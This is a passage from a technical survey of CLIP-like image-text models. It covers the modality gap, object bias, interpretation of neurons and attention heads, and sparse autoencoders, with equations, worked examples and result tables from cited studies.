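Real embeddings must keep length one, which complicates this. Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, give every image the value $\gamma$ in one extra coordinate and every caption the value $-\gamma$, and shrink the other coordinates to make room. If $h_i$ and $k_j$ are the image and caption vectors before this change, the similarity becomes

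$$x_i\cdot y_j=(1-\gamma^2)\,h_i\cdot k_j-\gamma^2$$

The softmax cancels the $-\gamma^2$, but the factor $1-\gamma^2$ remains and brings all the similarities closer together. A higher logit scale can undo that. If CLIP's entire gap of 0.82 lies along this coordinate, $\gamma$ is 0.41 and the factor is 0.83, so a scale of 120 with the gap gives the same probabilities as a scale of 100 without it. (CLIP's scale has a ceiling of 100, so its gap is not entirely free.)

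The sigmoid loss cancels nothing, but its learned bias can absorb the constant. A model without a gap, with scale $t$ and bias $b$, gives every pair the same score as a model with a gap whose scale and bias are

$$t'=\frac{t}{1-\gamma^2},\qquad b'=b+\frac{t\,\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.41, a scale of 100 and a bias of −27 become a scale of 120 and a bias of about −7. The gap lowers every similarity, so the bias doesn't need to be as negative. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (Sharma and Saxena, 2026) confirms that SigLIP models have a modality gap.

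### Separate starting points

This tolerance explains how a gap can survive training, but not how it arises. Liang and colleagues attribute it to the encoders' random initial weights. An untrained network maps all inputs into a narrow cone. In a randomly initialised ResNet, for example, pairs of image embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Each new set of random weights produces a different cone, even for the same data, so the embeddings from two encoders start far apart.

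Liang and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by training CLIP from scratch on COCO in two ways, both with a fixed logit scale of 100. From the usual start, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the other run, they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, which cut the initial gap to 0.04, and training widened it to 0.75. The cones make the final gap larger, but training produces a gap even without them.

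Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, also removed the difference between images and text by giving two encoders identical initial weights and training them on pairs of differently cropped, rotated and noisy versions of the same handwritten digit. At a logit scale of 100, the two sets of embeddings overlapped at first and separated as soon as training began. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, likewise found a gap in an idealised setting without the causes others had proposed, and suggested calling it the "contrastive gap".

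### Mismatched pairs and the logit scale

Liang and colleagues also moved CLIP's trained embeddings by hand and recomputed the loss. At a scale of 100, the loss was lowest at the original gap. At much lower scales, closing the gap reduced the loss. Consistent with this, fine-tuning at a scale of 10 or less closed the gap or greatly reduced it. In a simulation with six pairs on a sphere, the loss was lower with a gap only when two of the images were each closer to the other's caption than to their own.

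The factor $1-\gamma^2$ may explain why such mismatches matter. If an image is closer to a wrong caption than to its own, a high logit scale makes the model confidently wrong, which produces a large loss. Widening the gap brings all the similarities closer together and makes the model less confident. Yaras and colleagues show that the gap can grow early in training, when random weights leave most pairs mismatched.

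Once the model matches pairs correctly, it can lower its loss by becoming more confident. Closing the gap would increase its confidence, but so does raising the logit scale, and in their analysis the scale grows much faster than the gap shrinks. They prove that, if correct pairs keep a fixed lead over wrong ones, the gap at time $t$ shrinks no faster than $1/(\log t)^2$. A gap that followed this formula would halve between step 10,000 and about step 450,000. In a CLIP model they trained on 2,048 COCO pairs, the gap followed the predicted curve from step 100 on.

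### Information imbalance and object bias

Mismatches remain a problem after early training. An image shows far more than its caption mentions, and the image encoder can't predict which details the caption will include. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) call this information imbalance in *Two Effects, One Trigger* and consider it the main cause of the gap. The imbalance limits how similar an image can become to its own caption. Once that similarity reaches its limit, the loss can fall further only if the similarities to wrong captions fall, and moving the two modalities apart lowers them.

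One experiment tested whether the gap between image and text vectors depends on how much of the image the caption describes. It used pictures of digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. The images stayed the same throughout, while the captions named the digit and one to five of these attributes. The gap was smaller when the captions named more attributes, and with all five, training closed even a large initial gap. On 12 million real image-caption pairs from the web, cutting captions to a half or a quarter of their length widened the gap.

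In another test, they took a model trained on the full web captions and fine-tuned two copies on the quarter-length ones, which make matching less certain. Only one copy could adjust its logit scale. Both ended up with similarly uncertain probabilities, but the gap widened much more in the copy with the frozen scale. This fits the algebra, in which a wider gap acts like a lower scale.

The digit experiment by Mager and colleagues shows that embeddings can separate without an information imbalance, since neither encoder systematically received more information than the other. But each version of a digit had its own crop and noise, so neither embedding could be predicted exactly from the other. This uncertainty about the paired embedding may be the more general cause of the separation, and in CLIP it would come mainly from sparse captions.

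Information imbalance also explains object bias, the tendency of embeddings to reflect which objects a picture shows more than their attributes. Poor results on attributes are weak evidence for such a bias, because attributes may simply be harder to recognise. Schrodi and colleagues therefore measure it from similarities:

$$\text{MOAD}=\tfrac12\left(\bar s^{+}_{\text{obj}}-\bar s^{-}_{\text{obj}}\right)-\tfrac12\left(\bar s^{+}_{\text{att}}-\bar s^{-}_{\text{att}}\right)$$

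Here $\bar s^{+}_{\text{obj}}$ is the average similarity between two images with the same object, $\bar s^{-}_{\text{obj}}$ is the average between two images with different objects, and the other two terms are the corresponding averages for attributes. A positive value means objects affect similarity more than attributes do. Most of the 98 contrastive models examined had a positive value, though models trained on more data had lower values.

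The bias depends on how often captions name something when the image shows it, not on how common the word is overall. Attribute words outnumber object words in the captions of LAION-2B, a collection of two billion image-text pairs, but a photograph of a brown dog nearly always gets the word "dog" and seldom "brown". Schrodi and colleagues trained five models on the digit pictures, each with captions that always named a different factor, and every model became biased towards its own factor. We would expect this from the ideal score in the previous section. Reducing the bias may not help much, however. Models with less object bias were not clearly better at recognising attributes, whereas models that were good at recognising objects tended to be good at attributes too.

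### Whether the gap is a minimum of the loss

In *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) prove that with very many pairs and unrestricted encoders, the softmax loss is lowest when every image lies exactly on its caption, leaving no gap. They reach the same result when each modality must stay within a cone of fixed width. If images and captions occupy different subspaces, each leaving some dimensions unused, a gap remains at the optimum, equal to the smallest angle between the subspaces. Because CLIP's embeddings do leave dimensions unused, Yi, Douady and Chen conclude that this "dimension collapse" is the true origin of the gap. But they assume that the encoders can place any image exactly on its caption, which leaves out the uncertainty that sparse captions create.

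Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, reject dimension collapse as the cause. In their small simulations, the embeddings started with equal variation in every direction and still ended with a gap. They attribute the gap to the course of training, which starts with two tight clusters far apart, one of images and one of captions. Captions on the side nearer the images get more than their share of probability from the images, so the loss pushes them away, while it pulls in captions on the far side. This removes variation along the line between the clusters. Once each caption's probability, summed over all images, is about one, attraction and repulsion along that line cancel and the gradient there is zero. This leaves a constant gap perpendicular to the variation in both modalities, which does not affect the softmax output.

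The two analyses are compatible, since one describes the minimum of the loss and the other where training stops before reaching it. Neither explains why a gap opens between encoders that start in the same place. Mismatched or uncertain pairs at a high logit scale explain this better.

### What closing the gap changes

Across 98 models, Schrodi and colleagues found that those with larger gaps performed slightly better, but model size and training data explained more of the difference in performance. Among models trained on the same data, those with smaller gaps tended to perform better in seven of ten comparisons, though most of these results were not statistically significant.

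Experiments that change the gap directly have produced conflicting results. Liang and colleagues raised CLIP's accuracy on satellite images from 54.1% to 56.5% by narrowing the gap. They raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 90.1% to 90.8% by widening the gap. Widening it also made CLIP slightly less likely to give offensive labels to photographs of faces.

Much of the conflict disappears once one specifies the operation and the task. Sharma and Saxena tested frozen CLIP and SigLIP encoders on several data sets and found that a single direction accounted for at least 94% of the squared distance between the two means. They compared four ways of removing the gap. In ordinary retrieval, all the candidates are of the other modality from the query. In mixed retrieval, images and texts compete in one index. The table shows the average changes from unmodified embeddings:

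| Operation | Classification accuracy | Recall in ordinary retrieval | Ranking score in mixed retrieval (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each modality's average position along the gap direction | −2.1 points | −6.9 points | +0.132 |
| Delete the gap direction from every embedding | −2.1 points | −7.1 points | +0.135 |
| Delete it, then rescale to length one | −9.1 points | −14.3 points | +0.122 |
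| Subtract each modality's full mean, then rescale (mean-centring) | +2.5 points | −1.4 points | +0.169 |

Subtracting a fixed amount from the image embedding changed 27% of classifications. It would have changed none if the gap were exactly perpendicular to the differences between class prompts, but the prompts differ somewhat along the gap direction, so the gap biases classification toward or against particular classes. Rescaling does further damage in retrieval because each candidate needs a different factor, which reorders the candidates. Correcting for these factors restored 95% of the lost recall. In the mixed index, the unmodified embeddings ranked items of the query's own modality above almost every correct match, so removing the gap was almost certain to help.

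Clustering images and texts together also depends on absolute distance. The gap adds the same amount to every embedding's squared distance from the centre of its group, which makes all groups look more spread out. Grassucci and colleagues trained a model on COCO with added losses that pull matching pairs together and spread out their midpoints. The gap fell from 0.47 to 0.03, and V-measure, a clustering score out of 100, rose from 13.0 to 23.6, but the model ranked the right match first 70.3% of the time, down from 74.6%. Another model, with a fixed logit scale, had a gap of 0.12 but a V-measure no higher than the original's, so the added losses may have improved clustering in some way other than by closing the gap. With other changes to training, Yaras and colleagues mainly improved retrieval by reducing the gap, while Mager and colleagues, who also contrasted images with images and texts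 with texts, improved zero-shot classification and left retrieval about the same.

Closing the gap more clearly improves robustness. Chowers and colleagues moved the text embeddings towards the images, but only in directions perpendicular to the variation among the texts, which leaves every image's nearest text the same. When they then added random noise to the text embeddings, or rounded both sets of embeddings to save storage, fewer nearest neighbours changed than with the gap in place. Accuracy also rose in a question-answering test with reworded answers. Their proof of the robustness gain assumes that the model ranks texts by distance. With a plain inner product, noise in a text embedding changes its score by the same amount wherever the texts have been moved, so closing the gap would not help.

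A small distance between the means can also be misleading. In *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations*, Gupta, Reddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small linear layer on top of FLAVA, another image-text model, then added a softmax, which turns each embedding into positive numbers that sum to one. On COCO, the softmax reduced the distance between the means from 0.647 to 0.021. But these embeddings also lie closer together within each modality. Relative to the spread within each modality, the gap fell only from 0.73 to 0.48, and retrieval became slightly worse.

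### Text vectors as labels for image features

Researchers often name a direction in image embeddings after the text whose embedding matches it best. The gap makes these labels less reliable. For an image direction $f$, a text embedding $y_j$ and the mean text embedding $\bar y$,

$$f\cdot y_j=f\cdot\bar y+f\cdot(y_j-\bar y)$$

The first term is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect which text scores highest for a given direction. But it differs between directions, so "snow" may score higher for one direction than for another only because that direction points towards the average caption. Mean-centring removes this error.

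Mean-centring removes only the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. Sharma and Saxena could still tell the two groups apart afterwards in 21 of 23 combinations of encoder and data set. Schrodi and colleagues also compared how images and texts rank the neighbours of each class. In most of their tests, the rankings disagreed on about half of all pairs of classes, as unrelated rankings would. This result may overstate the mismatch, because it is hard to reconcile with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that text embeddings inherit a hierarchy from images. Still, the text closest to an image direction does not necessarily describe what that direction responds to, and one concept can have different directions in the two modalities.

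Centring also cannot supply a label for a property that captions never mention, such as the colour of a dog's collar. Some text will still score highest for a direction that encodes that colour, but it will be the wrong label. A label chosen by similarity is therefore a guess, and it should be tested on images with and without the property it names.

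## What individual neurons and attention heads represent

Researchers also look for features inside the image encoder, before it produces the embedding. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons in CLIP RN50x4, whose image encoder is a ResNet. The ResNet slides small learned filters over the picture and uses attention only in its last layer. A neuron is the output of one filter.

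Researchers used two methods to study what individual neurons respond to. The simpler method is to run a large set of images through the model and look at the ones that activate a neuron most. The other, feature visualisation, starts from an image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to increase the neuron's activation. This produces an exaggerated picture of whatever the neuron responds to.

While looking through the top images, Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found a neuron that responded to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. The team called such neurons multimodal, by analogy with a neuron in the human brain that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. The term is slightly misleading for CLIP, because the image encoder receives only pixels, even when an image contains written words. Training pushes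 it to treat the word "spider" like a picture of a spider, since the captions of both probably mention spiders.

OpenAI reported that most neurons in this model were easy to interpret. Some responded to art styles, the number of objects or signs of digital editing. One responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", which helps explain typographic attacks, where text placed in a picture changes how the model classifies it. Other neurons had harmful associations. A "Middle East" neuron was linked to terrorism, an "immigration" neuron responded to Latin America, and one neuron responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

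The researchers also noticed that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, but they found no San Francisco neuron and could not trace the recognition to a combination of simpler neurons such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the model encodes the city as a direction across many neurons, or in some more complicated way. A catalogue of neurons can therefore miss information that the model uses.

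Top images can also mislead, because they show only a neuron's strongest activations. Nick Cammarata, another member of the team, labelled more than 1,500 images to see what kinds of image produce each level of activation, and found that some neurons behave differently at medium and strong activation.

### Splitting the embedding by layer, head and patch

In a Vision Transformer, the class token's final vector is a sum of its starting value and what each attention and MLP step adds. Gandelsman and colleagues split the attention part further. In layer $l$, head $h$ gives position $i$ a weight $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ and multiplies that position's vector $z_i^{l-1}$ by a fixed matrix $W^{l,h}$. The head adds up the results, and the layer adds up its heads. The last matrix, $P$, maps the class token into the joint embedding space, and because it is linear it can be applied to each term separately:

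$$M(I)=P z_0^{0}+\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}c_{i,l,h}+\sum_{l}P\,m^{l},\qquad c_{i,l,h}=\alpha_i^{l,h}\,P\,W^{l,h}z_i^{l-1}$$

Here $M(I)$ is the image embedding before the model scales it to length one, $z_0^0$ is the class token's starting value, and $m^l$ is what the MLP in layer $l$ adds to the class token. For a ViT-L/14, the triple sum has 24 × 16 × 257 = 98,688 terms. A head's contribution is the sum of its terms over all positions, and a patch's contribution is the sum of the terms at its position over all heads and layers.

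Every term is a vector in the joint embedding space, so its inner product with a text embedding is meaningful. These inner products add up to the inner product of the whole image embedding with the text. (The equation leaves out layer normalisation. Gandelsman and colleagues run the model once, record how much the final normalisation rescales the vector, and treat that factor as a constant for the image.)

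Only a small part of this sum matters much for classification. Replacing all the direct MLP contributions with their averages lowers ImageNet accuracy by only about one point for a ViT-L/14, 1.7 points for a ViT-H/14, and 3.2 points for a ViT-B/16. Doing the same to all attention layers before the last four also makes little difference. In a ViT-L/14, that leaves the 64 heads of the last four layers to explain.

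### Naming a head's outputs with TextSpan

Gandelsman and colleagues describe each head with an algorithm called TextSpan, which searches for texts along whose directions the head's output varies most:

1. Run many images through the model and record the head's contribution to each embedding.
2. Embed a large pool of candidate texts, and keep only the part of each text vector that lies in the space the head's outputs occupy.
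3. For each text, compute its inner product with every head output, and choose the text whose inner products have the highest variance across images.
4. Subtract the chosen text's direction from all the head outputs and all the remaining text vectors, then return to step 3.

Suppose that a head's output varies in only two directions. After subtracting the average, it is (2, 1) for a bright red bus, (−2, 1) for a bright blue sea, (1, −1) for a sepia portrait and (−1, −1) for a grey street. The pool has three texts (all the numbers are invented):

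| Candidate text | Vector | Variance, round 1 | Vector after round 1 | Variance, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a red image" | (1, 0) | 2.5 | chosen | |
| "an orange image" | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.96 | (0, 0.6) | 0.36 |
| "a black-and-white image" | (0, −1) | 1 | (0, −1) | 1 |

The inner products with "a red image" (2, −2, 1 and −1) have the highest variance, so TextSpan chooses that text first. Removing the component along its direction leaves outputs of (0, 1), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, −1). The orange text had the second-highest variance in the first round, but mostly because it overlaps with the red one, so TextSpan chooses the black-and-white text in the second round. The two chosen texts account for all the variation. Variance doesn't depend on sign, so a chosen text may also describe what the head's output points away from.

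Applied to the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, TextSpan returned lists like these (layers and heads count from zero):

| Role | Layer and head | Two of the top five texts |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 22, 11 | "A charcoal gray color"; "Sepia-toned photograph" |
| Counting | 23, 10 | "Image with six subjects"; "An image of the number 3" |
| Locations | 21, 11 | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert"; "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
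| Letters | 22, 8 | "A photo with the letter V"; "A photo with the letter T" |
| None apparent | 22, 9 | "A photo of food"; "Hands in an embrace" |

People chose the role names after reading the lists. The counting head's list mixes the number of things in a picture with written numerals, much as the Spider-Man neuron responds to both the animal and the word. The name also doesn't imply that the head counts accurately, and CLIP is weak at counting. However, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) mentions a separate study, based on the geometry of head outputs, that also found letter heads in late layers.

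Some heads have no clear role. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that these heads may not represent any coherent property, that the pool of text descriptions may not include the right one, or that the heads may have a role only in combination with other heads.

### How much the candidate texts matter

TextSpan can only return texts from its pool. To build this pool, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for general characteristics of images, then for more examples of patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. The resulting 3,498 descriptions included extra coverage of some of the roles they later reported.

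To check the result, they replaced the contribution of each of the 64 heads with its projection onto 60 chosen texts, and everything else with its average. Accuracy was 72.77%, close to the full model's 75.25%. This supports the labels less than it seems to, because each head in a ViT-L/14 computes only 64 numbers per position (1,024 divided among 16 heads), so its output can vary in at most 64 directions. Almost any 60 independent directions in that space would capture most of the variation, regardless of how they were labeled.

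At every size tested, from 10 to 60 texts per head, the ChatGPT descriptions gave higher accuracy than an equally large pool of common English words or random vectors. A pool of 28,767 descriptions written for the ImageNet classes did better still when each head got only a few texts, but had little advantage at 60. The choice of pool therefore matters most for short lists, which are the only ones a person would read.

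Even a clear list of texts can leave an attention head's role undecided. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) object in *Debiasing CLIP* that summarising the texts takes a lot of manual work and often leads to no conclusion. They also found a separate representation of the association between a class and its background, so texts about water could fit either a head that represents the water background or one that represents the link between water and water birds.

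### Neurons that act through later attention heads

MLP neurons have little direct effect on the output, but they can affect it indirectly through later attention layers. A neuron computes an activation at every position, and what it adds to a patch can reach the output only through a later attention head.

One could instead replace a neuron's activations with their averages and rerun the rest of the model. This measures the neuron's total effect, but other neurons often encode the same concept, and later layers can make up for the missing one. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, therefore follow only the paths that run from a neuron through one later attention head and then straight to the output. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$, the sum over these paths is

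$$\phi_n(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\big(p_i(I)\,\alpha_i^{l',h}(I)\big)\big(P\,W^{l',h}w_n\big)$$

where $p_i(I)$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$ and $w_n$ is the fixed vector that it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. The first bracket depends on the image and the second does not. Each later head thus contributes a fixed direction, and the image determines only how much of it the head adds.

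They tested this on OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers. The second-order effects were largest for neurons in layers 8 to 10, just before or among the attention layers with the largest direct effects. Replacing the second-order effects of all layer 9 neurons with their averages cut ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. When they instead averaged the neurons' activations and let the change pass through later layers, accuracy was 52.3%, which shows how much the rest of the network can compensate.

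Each neuron's second-order effect mattered for fewer than 2% of images. Approximating each neuron's effect with a single direction left accuracy almost unchanged, even though in layer 9 that direction explained only 48.2% of the variance in the effect. The remaining variance apparently matters little for telling ImageNet classes apart, though it might matter for other tasks.

Gandelsman and colleagues describe a neuron by approximating its direction as a weighted sum of a few text embeddings, some with negative weights. The top words for one neuron were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". The texts chosen for the same neuron from a pool of full descriptions mentioned a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit, a celebrity caricature and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. Luxury could connect the yacht, the limousine and the suit, but it hardly fits the bullmastiff. Gandelsman and colleagues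 conclude that neurons are polysemantic. It took about 128 texts per neuron to come close to the model's original accuracy, many more than these short lists suggest.

The best evidence for the descriptions is that they predict CLIP's mistakes. To make CLIP confuse dogs with deer, Gandelsman and colleagues took the 100 neurons that best separated the two classes and collected the unrelated words in their descriptions. A language model wrote scenes containing a dog and some of these words, and an image generator drew them. After the researchers removed pictures that showed deer or lacked a dog, an average of 22.7 images out of 100 fooled the classifier. The average was only 0.3 with words from random neurons, and 3.3 with words chosen for their similarity to the difference between the two class names. The method worked less well on four other pairs of classes, with 5 to 8 successes per 100,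 but it still beat every alternative.

The second-order sum leaves out any effect a neuron has on neurons in later layers. It also leaves out any effect on where later heads attend, because the equation treats the attention weights as fixed.

### Neuron-head pairs in ResNet models

These methods don't carry over directly to the ResNet versions of CLIP, where a nonlinear step follows every addition, so the output is no longer a sum of layer contributions. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, get around this by analysing only the last convolutional layer and the attention pooling after it. There the embedding is a sum over pairs of one neuron $n$ and one head $h$, and the contribution of a pair is

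$$r^{n,h}(I)=\Big(\sum_i a_i^{h}(I)\,z_{i,n}(I)\Big)\,W^{h}_{n}$$

where $z_{i,n}$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$, $a_i^h$ is the attention weight and $W^h_n$ is the fixed row of the head's matrix that belongs to that neuron.

Bu and Gandelsman approximated the contribution of every neuron-head pair in RN50x16 with a single direction, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 70.7%. This follows from the equation, in which a number multiplies a fixed vector, although they present it as an empirical finding. The result for whole neurons is more informative, because a neuron's contribution is a sum over 48 heads in proportions that vary from image to image. One direction per neuron gave only 66.9% accuracy, while four gave 70.0%. Pairs are also sparse. Keeping the same 20% of them for every image and replacing the rest with their averages lowered accuracy by about five points.

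Some neuron-head pairs respond to a narrower concept than the neuron does. Neuron 624 responds to butterflies in general, while its contribution through head 21 is largest for clothing with butterflies on it. But the top word in this pair's text description is "butterfly", the description doesn't mention clothing, and the pair's direction is much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing". This may be because the text describes the direction that the pair adds to the embedding, whereas the top images show what makes the pair add a lot of it. The two can differ, so a label based on only one is incomplete. Bu and Gandelsman found the narrower concepts by comparing images, with help from ChatGPT, and report that many pairs are still polysemantic.

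### Whether larger models have clearer heads

Reading the texts for every head in several models takes a long time, so in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) showed ChatGPT five examples and had it label the property shared by the texts in each head's TextSpan list. They then checked by hand how many texts fitted the label. Their association score is the share of heads with at least three fitting texts. Their entanglement score rises when several heads share a label. It was 0.34 and 0.36 for the two large models and between 0.44 and 0.54 for the four smaller ones, which they take as a sign that heads in larger models are more specialised.

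In a follow-up, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, replaced the manual check with three language models. A text counts as fitting only if all three agree, and the Concept Consistency Score of a head is the number of fitting texts out of five. The published scores allow a comparison at the same threshold:

| Model | 2024: at least three texts fit | 2025: at least three texts fit | 2025: all five fit |
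|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 43.7% | 75.0% | 16.7% |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 35.4% | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 45.3% | 65.7% | 25.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 14.5% | 62.6% | 22.9% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 16.6% | 77.1% | 27.1% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 56.2% | 84.4% | 32.8% |

The large OpenCLIP model scores highest in every column. Among OpenAI's models, the large one is barely ahead in the 2024 results and last in the 2025 results at the same threshold, so the claim that larger models are easier to interpret is much less certain for OpenAI's models. The scores also depend heavily on the procedure. For OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the share of heads with at least three fitting texts rose from 16.6% in 2024 to 77.1% in 2025, even though the 2025 rule looks stricter.

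Broad labels may explain part of this. Some heads with a perfect score in 2025 have labels such as "Descriptions", "Subjects" or "Visual", which would fit almost any text. The language models' judgments agreed well with a human judge's on 100 texts, but the judge was one of the authors and assessed only whether the texts fitted the labels, not whether the labels were specific enough to be useful.

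Pruning experiments give better evidence that some labels are right. Madasu and colleagues switched off the heads labelled "locations" in OpenAI's ViT-B/16, and its accuracy at recognising the country where a photograph was taken fell from 22.81% to 14.09%. Switching off heads with unrelated labels had little effect. More generally, removing all the heads with a perfect score hurt performance more than removing the same number of random heads, though the difference was smaller in large models. In OpenAI's ViT-L/14, nine of the 16 heads with a perfect score are labelled "locations". If that many heads contribute to recognising places, it is less surprising that nobody found a single neuron for San Francisco.

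### Switching off one head at a time

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, tested heads without labelling them. Their model was a ViT-B trained on Chinese captions, with 144 heads in 12 layers. They suppressed one head at a time by cutting its attention to image patches to a tenth and rescaling the weights, which shifted attention to the class token. Later layers received the changed vectors, so the test measures a head's indirect effects through those layers as well as its direct effect.

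The score was the average of three recall percentages for finding the right image from a caption, and it started at 79.9. For most heads, suppression changed the score by only a few tenths of a point. The largest gain was 1.2 points and the largest drop was 3.7. Suppressing one head in the fourth layer lowered the score by 2.7 points, even though early attention layers had almost no direct effect in the OpenCLIP models that Gandelsman and colleagues studied. A description of the last four layers therefore leaves out earlier heads whose output later layers depend on.

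Suppressing all the heads that had seemed harmful individually raised the score by 2.6 points on the images used to choose the heads, and by 1.5 points on new ones. An automatic search for the best combination suppressed 30 to 40% of the heads and also improved retrieval in English CLIP models. But these heads were harmful only for certain images. In an English ViT-B, suppressing the combination found by the search raised the rate at which the right photograph came first from 74.8% to 77.4%, but for pictures of computer code, calculations and Chinese text, the rate fell from 17.1% to 14.6%. Lin and colleagues had chosen the heads using 1,000 ordinary captioned photographs, on which suppressing a head useful mainly for reading would probably have done little harm.

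## Splitting activations into sparse features

Because many neurons and heads are polysemantic, researchers also look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a much smaller network trained on the frozen model's activations. The SAE turns each activation into a code whose coordinates, called latents, each correspond to one direction in the SAE's learned dictionary.

### More features than dimensions

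Superposition is a common explanation for polysemantic neurons, as Pach and colleagues (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. According to this hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions because the features' directions may overlap.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers but has to represent three features, "dog", "bus" and "snow". Their directions can point 120 degrees apart:

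$$\text{dog}=(1,\,0),\qquad \text{bus}=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad \text{snow}=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

To read a feature, we take the inner product of the activation with the feature's direction and treat negative results as zero. A picture with only a dog has the activation (1, 0). The inner products are 1 for dog and −0.5 for the other two features, so the readings are exactly right. If the picture shows a dog and a bus, the activation is the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87), and both readings are 0.5, half the true strength. If all three features are present, their directions sum to zero, so every reading is zero.

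Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once. This is realistic for photographs, each of which shows only a few of the thousands of things a model can recognise. The interference is also much weaker in 768 dimensions, which have room for many thousands of nearly perpendicular directions.

The "neurons" in this example are the two coordinates. The first coordinate is positive for dogs and negative for both buses and snow, so it is polysemantic even though each feature has its own direction. An SAE is meant to recover those directions from the activations alone.

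### Encoding and decoding a vector

The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a code $z$ with one entry per latent, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary directions, usually of length one, and $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets. The simplest training loss is

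$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, makes every active latent costly, and $\lambda$ sets the price.

Take the three directions above as both dictionary and encoder weights, with all offsets at zero, and encode the vector (0.9, 0.2):

1. The inner products are 0.90 for dog, −0.28 for bus and −0.62 for snow.
2. ReLU leaves the code (0.90, 0, 0).
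3. The decoder returns 0.90 × (1, 0), or (0.90, 0).
4. The error is (0, 0.2), with a squared length of 0.04. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.09 and the loss is 0.13.

Lowering the dog latent to 0.85 would reduce the loss slightly, to 0.1275, because the penalty would fall by more than the error would rise. In general, the L1 penalty lowers a lone active latent by $\lambda/2$ and removes any feature weaker than that from the code. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, name this shrinkage as the main drawback of L1.

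A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty. With $k=1$, the dog latent in the example stays at 0.90. But $k$ is the same for every image, so a picture with a dog and a bus would lose one of the two latents. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents across a batch, so a crowded picture can use more of them than a plain one.

Matryoshka SAEs add up several reconstruction losses. In the version Pach and colleagues used, the latents have a fixed order, and the decoder reconstructs the activation from a small first group alone, then from a larger group that includes the first, then from all the latents. Zaigrajew and colleagues instead vary how many of the strongest latents the decoder may use, from 64 up to all 6,144. Both versions are meant to produce a hierarchy from coarse features to fine ones.

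### Patch tokens, class token or final embedding

An SAE can only reveal what is in the activations it reads, so the choice of activations matters. When an SAE reads patch tokens, each latent's activations form a rough map over the picture. A latent for dogs' noses, for example, should be active at the patches that show the nose. However, many latents are active at each patch. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) found 300 to 700 per patch in a ViT-B/32, with the most in the centre of the image. SAEs on the language model GPT-2 had 20 to 50 per token.

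The class token gathers information from the whole picture, so its latents describe the image without locating anything in it. In Joseph and colleagues' models, the class token had few active latents in the early layers and many more from about the sixth or seventh. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) uses the class token after the last block, with 30,000 latents, of which up to 64 can be active. Only a normalisation and a linear map follow, so it is relatively easy to work out how a latent affects the similarity score.

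Zaigrajew and colleagues apply SAEs to the final embedding. The dictionary directions then lie in the joint embedding space, so researchers can compare them with text embeddings and use the same SAE to encode captions, although a concept may not activate the same latent for images and text. But the final embedding contains only information that reaches the model's output, and none of it is tied to a specific image patch. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) also distinguishes latents within one SAE by their "information scope", which it measures with a Contextual Dependency Score.

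### The monosemanticity score

A dictionary can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to inspect. Pach and colleagues therefore score each latent by how similar the images that activate it are. They rescale its activations to run from 0 to 1, giving image $n$ a weight $a_n$, and use DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, to measure the similarity $s_{nm}$ between two images. The score is a weighted average over all pairs:

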